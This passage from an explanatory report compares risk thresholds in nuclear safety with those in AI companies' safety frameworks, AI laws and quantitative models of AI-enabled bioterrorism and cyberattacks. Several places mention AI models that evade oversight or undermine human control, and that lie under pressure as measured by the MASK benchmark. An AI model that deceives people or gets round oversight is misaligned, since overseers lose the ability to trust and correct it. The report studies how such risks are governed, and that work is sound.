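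The other input, the chance of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is much harder to estimate. If it were only one in a million, the total in the example would be two in a billion, close to the original figure. Someone who claims a risk of one in a billion therefore needs a reason to think the catastrophe is unlikely even if the calculation is wrong, but the formula doesn't prove that the real risk is a thousand times higher.

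A flaw in the calculation of a moderate accident probability might just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. If the calculated figure is one in a billion, the true risk can't be much lower, but it could be much higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which discusses the dangers of scientific experiments, reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. At that level, the chance of an error somewhere in the reasoning matters far more than the number.

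Another objection is that no argument is certain, so the problem can never go away. Ord and colleagues reply that a second, independent argument can reduce it. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. As with the generators and the pump, this works only if the arguments share no weakness, so two teams that make the same assumption about pilots don't provide independent arguments.

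The problem also affects less extreme limits if the model is likely enough to be wrong. Suppose a reactor has a calculated core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times better than the American goal of 1 in 10,000. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the analysts have missed something important, and the frequency in that case is 1 in 1,000, the overall frequency is about 1.1 in 10,000, which narrowly misses the goal. This is a good reason for regulators to require several layers of protection even when the calculated risk is below the limit.

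### Finding weak points

Defenders of risk assessment say that much of its value lies in comparing dangers. In the invented plant with the shared cause, halving the generators' other failures would reduce the core damage frequency by less than 1 per cent, while eliminating the shared cause would reduce it by about 99 per cent. If power cuts happened once a year instead of once in 10 years, the core damage frequency would be ten times higher, but eliminating the shared cause would still be by far the better choice.

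The NRC relies on such comparisons when a plant wants to change its equipment or procedures. Its analysts run the same model with and without the change and compare the results, much as NASA compared launchers. The method also has a good record of finding problems. The 1975 study found that a small pipe break could be a bigger risk than the large break designers had concentrated on. Later studies drew attention to fires, floods and long power cuts. Between the mid-1990s and about 2015, the calculated chance of a core damage accident somewhere in the United States fell from about 1 in 100 a year to 1 in 200, partly because operators improved their plants and partly because analysts changed their models.

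But a ranking can't include a danger nobody has thought of. If the model of the invented plant omitted the shared cause, halving the generators' failures would appear to halve the risk, and addressing the shared cause, a far better improvement, wouldn't be on the list. Analysts paid little attention to the risk from reactors shut down for maintenance until a French study around 1990 found that it could be comparable to the risk at full power.

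### When there is enough to learn from

Risk assessment works best when analysts can check its parts, even if they can't check the total. Reactors differ, but many use similar pumps, valves and generators, which operators test often. If 100 plants each test a generator every month, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 per test produces about 12 failures in 10 years. When the NRC compared the component failure rates used in risk assessments with operating experience, it found them generally consistent. Its estimates for whole safety systems also agreed reasonably well with experience for four of the five types it compared, and it had too little data to judge the fifth.

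Near misses can be used to check how failures of different parts are connected. Suppose 100 plants like the invented one test both safety systems together every month. If one in ten failures had a shared cause, both systems would fail together in about two tests over 20 years, on average. If all failures were independent, the chance of at least one such test would be about 2 per cent. The operators would probably discover the shared cause within a couple of decades, whereas a core damage accident would occur somewhere in the group only about once in 1,000 years, on average. Routine tests would not reveal the danger from a rare tsunami, though.

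The NRC runs a programme, required by Congress, in which analysts estimate the chance that a real incident would have gone on to damage the core. A serious incident can also show that the model itself needs to change. The 1975 study gave only a cursory analysis of a fire that year at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, but analysts later used lessons from the fire to build detailed fire models for other plants.

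All this learning depends on designs staying similar enough for old experience to apply. Frontier AI developers release new models every few months, so they have much less time to gather experience with each one. Even experience with a familiar design can mislead if one part changes. Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for all its aircraft, and decades of experience with earlier 737s may have made those assumptions seem safe, although the pilots of those earlier planes had never flown with MCAS.

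## Which thresholds do AI companies and AI laws set?

AI developers have little accident data from which to calculate risk, so they mostly set capability thresholds, and they describe most of these in words. A few include numbers, such as a test score or a speed of research. AI laws contain more exact numbers, but only for the amount of computation used in training and the size of a catastrophe. The laws leave companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

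### Anthropic's original safety levels

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's framework. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that could act autonomously at a low level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

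Anthropic described the levels in words but used numbers in its testing plan. It would test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computation. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of ASL-3. A model that narrowly avoided the warning would be tested again after at most a fourfold increase, when it should still be below ASL-3.

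In practice, Anthropic could not measure this sixfold buffer. In the October 2024 entry of its public policy history, the company acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer (Anthropic, 2026). Its techniques did not allow it to predict the buffer with confidence, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. It had also finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushed work.

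A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had passed a threshold and ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The main chapters of the version that took effect on 8 July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), cover recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and reports on risk, while the notes on the safety levels are in an appendix. The policy still has capability thresholds. In May, Anthropic revised the one for producing new chemical or biological weapons, and another covers AI that greatly speeds up AI research.

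### Thresholds in words

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses thresholds called *critical capability levels*. To set one, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the critical level if, in the company's reference scenarios, it helps people with modest resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Only help beyond what those people would have without generative AI counts.

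Expected harm depends on probability as well as severity. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by 1 in 10,000, which adds an average of 10 deaths a year. The definition gives no figure for how large the increase must be, so the company's experts have to decide whether this one is large enough.

Google DeepMind also sets *alert thresholds*, which should warn staff that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response, usually stronger safeguards. If they judge that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks are acceptable, they may move the alert threshold instead. That is reasonable if the original test was too easy. But it means that the people who respond to an alert can also change what triggers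 it, and they don't have to keep a fixed distance between the alert threshold and the critical level.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower *tracked capability levels* for abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. One covers models with situational awareness that can get round basic oversight, to the extent that the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

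OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each type of risk. At the High level, a model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical level, a model creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production of a biological threat without human help |
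| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research |

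OpenAI begins with automated tests and chooses in advance what score would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then considers all the evidence, not just the score, using what OpenAI calls "holistic judgment", and makes a recommendation to the company's top leadership.

In the summer of 2026, Astra became the first model that OpenAI judged to have reached a Critical threshold, in this case the one for cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had this capability.

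OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra met the threshold, and *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that material from the test had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did much better on it than OpenAI's previous model. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it succeeded against both.

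This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but it doesn't settle how many systems count as "many" or how well defended a "hardened" system must be. OpenAI read the threshold cautiously, but a company in more of a hurry could have argued from the same wording that one browser and one operating system were not enough to meet it.

OpenAI also had to judge what crossing the threshold required. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a "Critical standard", but does not define that standard. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training and testing, tightened its security and continued smaller-scale work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI promised to revise the framework. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than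 four weeks after the first announcement, with stronger protections against misuse and a system to monitor the model's behaviour.

### Thresholds with numbers

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is unusual because it includes a number. A model reaches it either by being a "superhuman research-scientist agent" or by causing a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of this pace, which implies that such a step took about 20 weeks in 2024.

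The fraction is precise, but applying it requires deciding what counts as a generation. Suppose OpenAI releases two improved models, each after four weeks of work. If each is a generation, research is going five times as fast as in 2024. If the two together count as one, research is going only two and a half times as fast, and the model is well short of the threshold. OpenAI would also have to judge how much of the speed-up the model had caused, since the company might also have hired more researchers or bought more chips.

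This part of the threshold would also be met late. If the faster pace has to last three months, OpenAI would go through about three generations before a model qualified, which is more than a year of progress at the 2024 speed. OpenAI accepts this and calls the measure a "lagging indicator". The other half of the definition, the superhuman agent, is supposed to provide an earlier warning, but it has no numerical threshold.

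*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, argues that OpenAI needs a criterion to distinguish such an agent from existing systems that outperform people at narrow tasks. It also points out that OpenAI used outside evaluators for the biological and cyber abilities of its GPT-5.5 model, but not for self-improvement. Outside evaluation matters more when the definition is so vague.

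Google DeepMind covers the same danger without a number. A model reaches the company's lower critical level for AI research when its use leads to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which could mean a doubling of the rate or a tenfold increase. The higher level is more concrete and applies to a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. The company knows what its teams cost, so it can at least measure the cost part of that threshold.

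xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, came closest to a purely numerical rule. Under its risk management framework of August 2025, a model was fit to deploy if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as those for help with biological weapons. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model under pressure will contradict its own beliefs.

Anyone who can run the tests can check whether a model meets these cut-offs, which is an advantage over terms like "many" and "substantially". But the cut-offs are hard to connect with harm. If a model answers 1 in 20 dangerous requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 14 phrasings of a request has a better than even chance of getting an answer. A model that lies 49 per cent of the time on MASK passes and one that lies 51 per cent of the time fails, although the second is hardly more likely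 to escape human control. Google DeepMind uses its judgment when it assesses a model, whereas xAI used its judgment when it chose the tests and the pass marks.

### When the remaining risk is acceptable

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the company must decide whether the risk remaining after safeguards is low enough. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind requires the remaining risk to be at an "acceptable level". It acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective, and it wants safeguards to be proportionate to the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation".

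Competitors' models can affect this decision. Both companies measure a model's ability to help with biological weapons against a fixed baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI. But when Google DeepMind judges the remaining risk of misuse, it considers whether other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards. If so, releasing its own model adds little risk.

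OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than Google DeepMind's, but under either policy the standard for releasing a model above a capability threshold can loosen while the threshold stays the same. This could lead to the "risk creep" that worries the Frontier Model Forum.

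METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 companies' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Eight of the policies included conditions for halting development, and all 12 included provisions for updating the policy.

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies. The researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that promotes risk management for AI. They used 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. For each company on each criterion, they recorded a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

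Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers calculated that a company would score 51 per cent if it matched the best of the twelve companies on every criterion.

Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state the maximum risk it would accept, as a probability and a severity. They wanted it then to choose a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard for its safeguards, and to use a risk model to explain why meeting the standard keeps the risk below the maximum. For example, a company might decide that if a model scores above some level on a test of biological knowledge, its safeguards must block a stated share of expert attempts to misuse it.

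No company scored as much as 25 per cent for defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, either numerical or descriptive. Companies also left themselves discretion with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate", even for major steps such as pausing development. The researchers gave two reasons for wanting an explicit maximum level of risk. Without one, the risk a company accepts is only implicit in its choice of safeguards, which outsiders can't easily examine. A stated maximum would also make it obvious if the company later weakened its standard.

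It may be unfair to give an AI company a low score for not stating a limit that nobody yet knows how to check. The criteria come from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their methods. Nuclear analysts can calculate the probability of core damage partly because operators have tested thousands of pumps and generators. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a field as young as AI safety. The older industries also disagree about whether to set numerical limits. American nuclear regulators left their numerical health goals out of the final licensing rule for new reactors, and some Norwegian experts wanted to drop offshore risk limits.

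Judging by the scores, the objection seems right about thresholds and mostly wrong about governance. In risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds, the best practices of all twelve companies combined would score only 28 per cent, so there was little good practice to copy. In governance, the combined best practices would score 75 per cent, but the median company scored 20 per cent. A company can appoint an auditor or name the person who has the final say without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, yet seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

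Stelling and colleagues reply that AI may need more foresight than the older industries did, because those industries improved by learning from accidents and some AI accidents could be irreversible. That is a good argument for planning early, but it doesn't make the probabilities easier to estimate.

The scores have other limitations. The researchers assessed what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and checked whether commitments existed more than how good they were. The scoring was partly subjective, and the benchmark came from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the assessment. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both replaced their frameworks since then, so the scores describe the industry as it was in 2025.

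### Numbers in the law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A model trained on 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would pass the European threshold in about three days and the Californian one in about a month.

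Both numbers serve as an initial screen for models, not as limits on training. In the EU, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold as technology develops.

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the Act. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a developer that signs the Code must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. For each systemic risk, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must also explain how it uses these tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The Code allows but does not require estimates of the probability of harm.

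California's law defines the harm more precisely, describing a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes the thresholds they use to identify models with such abilities. The state can fine them for breaking their framework, but it does not set the thresholds.

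California's definition of a catastrophe covers much smaller events than OpenAI's definition of severe harm. An attack that killed 500 people would be ten times the state's minimum but would not reach the "thousands" in OpenAI's framework, which predates the law. A company that sets its thresholds only for the largest disasters could therefore miss abilities that the law is meant to cover.

As first passed by the legislature, New York's RAISE Act would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

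| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Size of harm | No number of deaths or dollars | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | Same as California |
| Who chooses the computation threshold | EU legislators, with changes by the Commission | State legislature | State legislature |
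| Who chooses the capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |

All three laws specify which developers must have thresholds but let those developers set the thresholds themselves. In 1991, Norway similarly let oil companies set their own limits for offshore platforms, and the companies mostly chose limits that rarely constrained them. Under New York's abandoned ban, by contrast, a court could have found a risk unreasonable even if the developer's own framework allowed it.

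### No maximum probability

None of these company or legal thresholds sets a maximum probability of harm, though several specify a severity. On the F–N diagrams that regulators use for societal risk, California's definition would fix a point on the horizontal axis, at just over 50 deaths or serious injuries, but no frequency on the vertical axis. Instead of a frequency, the law relies on the words "foreseeable and material". It has no number that would distinguish a model with a 1 in 10 chance of causing such an incident in a year from one with a 1 in 100,000 chance.

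Anthropic's policy now calls for Risk Reports that, in Anthropic's description, "quantify risk across all our deployed models", which is a step towards probabilities. An estimate works as a risk threshold only if the company has said beforehand what figure would be too high. Even without such a limit, the estimates would be useful because outsiders could compare them over time and challenge the assumptions behind them.

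## Can a limit on the probability of catastrophe be applied to AI?

Researchers have proposed limits on the probability of an AI catastrophe and have started to estimate the probabilities involved. The estimates can sometimes show that a risk is probably too high, but they can't show that it is as low as nuclear or aviation regulators require. A limit could therefore help a company set its capability thresholds, but no regulator could yet confirm that the company had met the limit.

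### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose setting capability thresholds in three steps. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is too much. Analysts then build a *risk model*, which traces how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. Finally, they use the model to find the capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards.

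Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups a year try to start an epidemic and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The yearly risk is then 2 in 10,000. If a regulator allows AI to add at most 1 in 1,000 to this, an AI system may raise each group's chance to 6 in 100,000. The capability threshold is therefore the point at which the system makes a group six times as likely to succeed. But if the system also encourages another 20 groups to try, which testing its abilities would not reveal, the same limit allows each group a chance of only 3 in 100,000.

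In 2024, Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly considered whether an AI system's ability could cause a disaster, not how likely it was to do so. This can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may have no access to the system. It can also make thresholds inconsistent, because a company might accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological attacks without noticing. Estimating both risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, would make the difference visible.

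Whoever sets the limit also has to decide which harms count. A limit on harm within 12 months suits a company's yearly planning, but it could miss harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm anywhere in the world, and perhaps only direct effects, which would include an attack but not the loss of jobs to AI. They also suggest measuring added risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

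They want these estimates to inform decisions but not determine them, because the estimates are still unreliable. If a risk estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to run more tests or notify its board or a regulator, either of which could have a veto. A company could also keep a capability threshold that looked too loose if it had good reasons to distrust the estimate. This flexibility is sensible given the quality of the estimates, but it allows some of the motivated reasoning that a fixed limit is supposed to prevent.

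Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, want the limit to be more binding. Ideally, they would state it as a yearly probability of a given amount of damage. Where severity is hard to measure, they would describe the event in words but still give a probability. Their example is a limit of 10 per cent a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. An explicit limit isn't necessarily strict, since a 10 per cent chance each year amounts to a 65 per cent chance of at least one such attack in ten years.

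*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* pairs each level of capability with a standard for safeguards, as do the criteria that Stelling and colleagues used to score companies. A developer that can't meet the standard must pause development. In the paper's fictional example, once a model scores 60 per cent on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of causing $500 million of damage below 1 per cent. According to a footnote, establishing such links between test scores and harm "remains challenging".

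Both groups of researchers think that regulators should ultimately set the limit. Until they do, Campos and colleagues want companies to publish their own.

### Total risk and a risk budget

A limit doesn't help much if a company counts only the dangers on its own list. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, found that five companies' frameworks, as they stood in early 2025, identified individual risks but never estimated the total. That total would include the chance that a company had overlooked a danger, that its tests had missed an ability or that its safeguards would fail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, published the paper as the writers' own views.

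Anthropic left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues replied that Anthropic could justify the omission with an estimate that the risk was below a stated figure, but not with a lack of understanding. They want companies to publish numbers, even guesses, and expect honest estimates to be alarming enough to stop development. A company that disagrees could respond by publishing its reasoning.

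A guess about unknown dangers can outweigh all the risks a company has calculated. If a company calculates a risk of 1 in 10,000 from the dangers on its list and guesses 1 in 100 for all others, its total is about 1 in 100, and remains so even if it eliminates every danger on the list. That total may well be an honest estimate, but it gives the company little guidance on which safeguards to build.

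Campos and colleagues compare a risk limit to a budget that a developer can divide among the capabilities it wants to develop. A budget for all of society would have to cover every developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that society accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of an AI catastrophe each year. If five developers share this equally, and each divides its share equally among four kinds of harm (biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control and everything else), each developer has a limit of 5 in a million a year for each kind.

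How strict the overall limit is depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. If it would kill everyone, each person's risk would be 1 in 10,000 a year, the most that HSE normally tolerates for a member of the public. If it would kill 100,000 people, the average person's risk would be 80,000 times smaller. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) points out that the severity of extinction "would appear to be infinite". Multiplying probability by severity is therefore not much help for extinction, because any probability above zero would be too high. A limit on the probability of a specified event avoids that problem.

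No safety record could confirm a risk as low as 5 in a million. An analyst would need about 600,000 developer-years without a catastrophe to be 95 per cent confident of it. Five developers with identical risks would take 120,000 years to accumulate that many, and their models would have to stay the same throughout. Three years without a catastrophe are compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 60 per cent.

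Analysts would therefore have to calculate the risk from its parts, as they do for reactors. Developers can test some of the parts, such as whether a model gives useful laboratory advice and how often its safeguards block a dangerous request. But they can't test how many people would attempt an attack, and if the estimate of that number is wrong by a factor of ten, the calculated risk will be wrong by about as much. The whole calculation might also be flawed. If there is a 1 per cent chance that it is, and the yearly risk would then be 1 in 1,000, the formula of Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg adds 10 in a million to the yearly risk, which is twice the allowance.

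### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Some of the most direct estimates come from surveys. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then re-estimated it for various scenarios. A second group of 22 forecasters with strong records predicting world events gave similar estimates.

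| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with protections against misuse of AI and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The experts thus expected safeguards to remove most of the added risk, leaving 0.1 percentage points, or 1,000 in a million. In the invented budget, the five developers together may add only 25 in a million through biological attacks, a fortieth of that. Nobody can tell from a survey whether the actual remaining risk is 1,000 in a million or 25 in a million.

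Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the median expert's estimate should have risen to 1.5 per cent immediately, although doing well on a written test is different from helping a beginner in a laboratory.

The non-profit Active Site tested laboratory skills directly in a randomised trial with 153 novices in 2025. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. Over eight weeks, about five people in the internet group (6.6 per cent) and four in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks needed to reconstruct a virus. The trial found no sign that AI helped, but with so few people succeeding, it could easily have missed a modest benefit.

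Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict these results. The median prediction was 12 per cent for the internet group and 27 per cent for the group with AI. Virologists did worst, predicting 30 and 40 per cent, and forecasters with strong general records did best, predicting 8 and 16 per cent. Knowing the science evidently did not make people good at predicting how much AI would help, although the groups were small.

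The same forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was 0.3 per cent, but a quarter said 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter said 1 per cent or more, so the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the trial results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2 per cent.

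That is a fairly small change after such a large error, perhaps because the trial tested only one step towards an attack and used models from mid-2025. The forecasters said a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed would raise their median estimate to only 0.7 per cent. Their estimates were closer together in the second survey, but they had seen one another's answers by then, so the agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

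### Models of biological and cyber misuse

A risk model breaks an estimate into parts that people can argue about separately. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built one for epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. It has six inputs:

- how many people have a given level of education
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share the authorities would catch or stop
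- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to become an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti compared today's risk with a scenario in which AI enables an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps to plan attacks. Without further safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. The 90 per cent range for the probability in the AI scenario is 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six experts and five forecasters reviewed the work and gave somewhat lower estimates, with the median rising from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent.

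The risk depends heavily on how many people would try to make a virus. Righetti assumes that about 3 in 100 million of the graduates who could make one would try each year, and that AI would double this. Such attacks are so rare that there is little evidence to distinguish 3 in 100 million from 30 in 100 million.

These figures allow a rough version of Koessler and colleagues' third step. Suppose a regulator lets AI add at most 0.1 percentage points a year to the risk of an epidemic. In Righetti's scenario, an extra 10 graduates in every 100 who can make the virus add about 0.85 points. If the risk rises in proportion, AI would reach the limit once it enabled about 1.2 more graduates in every 100 to make the virus. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in the share who succeed from 1 to 2.2 per cent, a trial would need about 3,400 participants, over 20 times as many as Active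 Site had. If the limit were instead 25 in a million, as in the invented budget, AI would reach it after enabling about 3 more graduates in 10,000, and the trial would need over 3 million people.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattack risk, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each combines the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the damage from a successful attack. Experts estimated how these would change if AI could solve particular tasks from two cybersecurity benchmarks. In seven of the nine models, the AI available at the time raised the expected losses.

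Expert estimates were hard to collect. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, but only nine agreed to take part, and they covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other scenarios, the researchers used a language model playing five different experts, and one human expert checked its answers. On the ransomware scenario, where they compared the two methods, the human estimates of the added risk were higher than the model's, in the most extreme case by a factor of more than ten.

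Moderate disagreements can produce a gap that large because the inputs are multiplied together. If one estimator gives half as many attackers, half as many attempts and half as much damage as another, the estimated losses are one-eighth as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) used a similar calculation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, but chose many of the inputs for illustration. Their baseline for worldwide cybercrime losses is $500 billion a year, with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI increased cybercrime by 1 per cent, the added loss would be between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. Based only on the $16.6 billion of losses reported to the FBI in 2024, it would be $166 million. The added loss would exceed a limit of $500 million a year under the worldwide baseline but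 fall below it under the FBI baseline. Anterola and colleagues decided that the evidence on biological attacks was too limited to support any number.

### How much risk would AI's benefits justify?

Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not determine how much risk to accept. Many regulators have copied limits from other industries, but Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. They think AI may require comparing costs and benefits instead, because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry.

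*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) weighs the risk of extinction against the higher living standards that AI could bring. The acceptable risk depends mostly on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Under *log utility*, a common assumption in economics, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Large gains from AI could then justify a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. If the value of an extra pound falls faster than this, the acceptable risk is much lower.

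A simple version with illustrative numbers shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep what it has gained. Let a year of life at today's living standards be worth 6 units, where one unit is the value of a year's consumption today. Under log utility, each year of growth adds about 0.1 units, while the 1 per cent risk is an expected loss of 0.06 units, so it is worth continuing. But the expected loss grows as life gets better. When a year of life is worth 10 units, the expected loss is 0.1 units, which cancels out the gain. That happens after 40 years, by which time there is a 33 per cent chance that AI has killed everyone.

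| Value of an extra pound when consumption doubles | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to a half | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Falls to a quarter | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% |
| Falls to an eighth | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% |

The AI system is equally dangerous in all three rows, but the acceptable risk changes more than tenfold because of an assumption about people's preferences, much as van Dantzig's best flood probability depended on the interest rate. In the second and third rows, consumption alone can improve life only up to a limit, so even enormous growth can't justify a large risk. Jones found that this caution extends to scenarios with explosive growth. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), the main exception is when people expect AI to greatly lengthen their lives, because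 they are then risking years of life to gain more of them.

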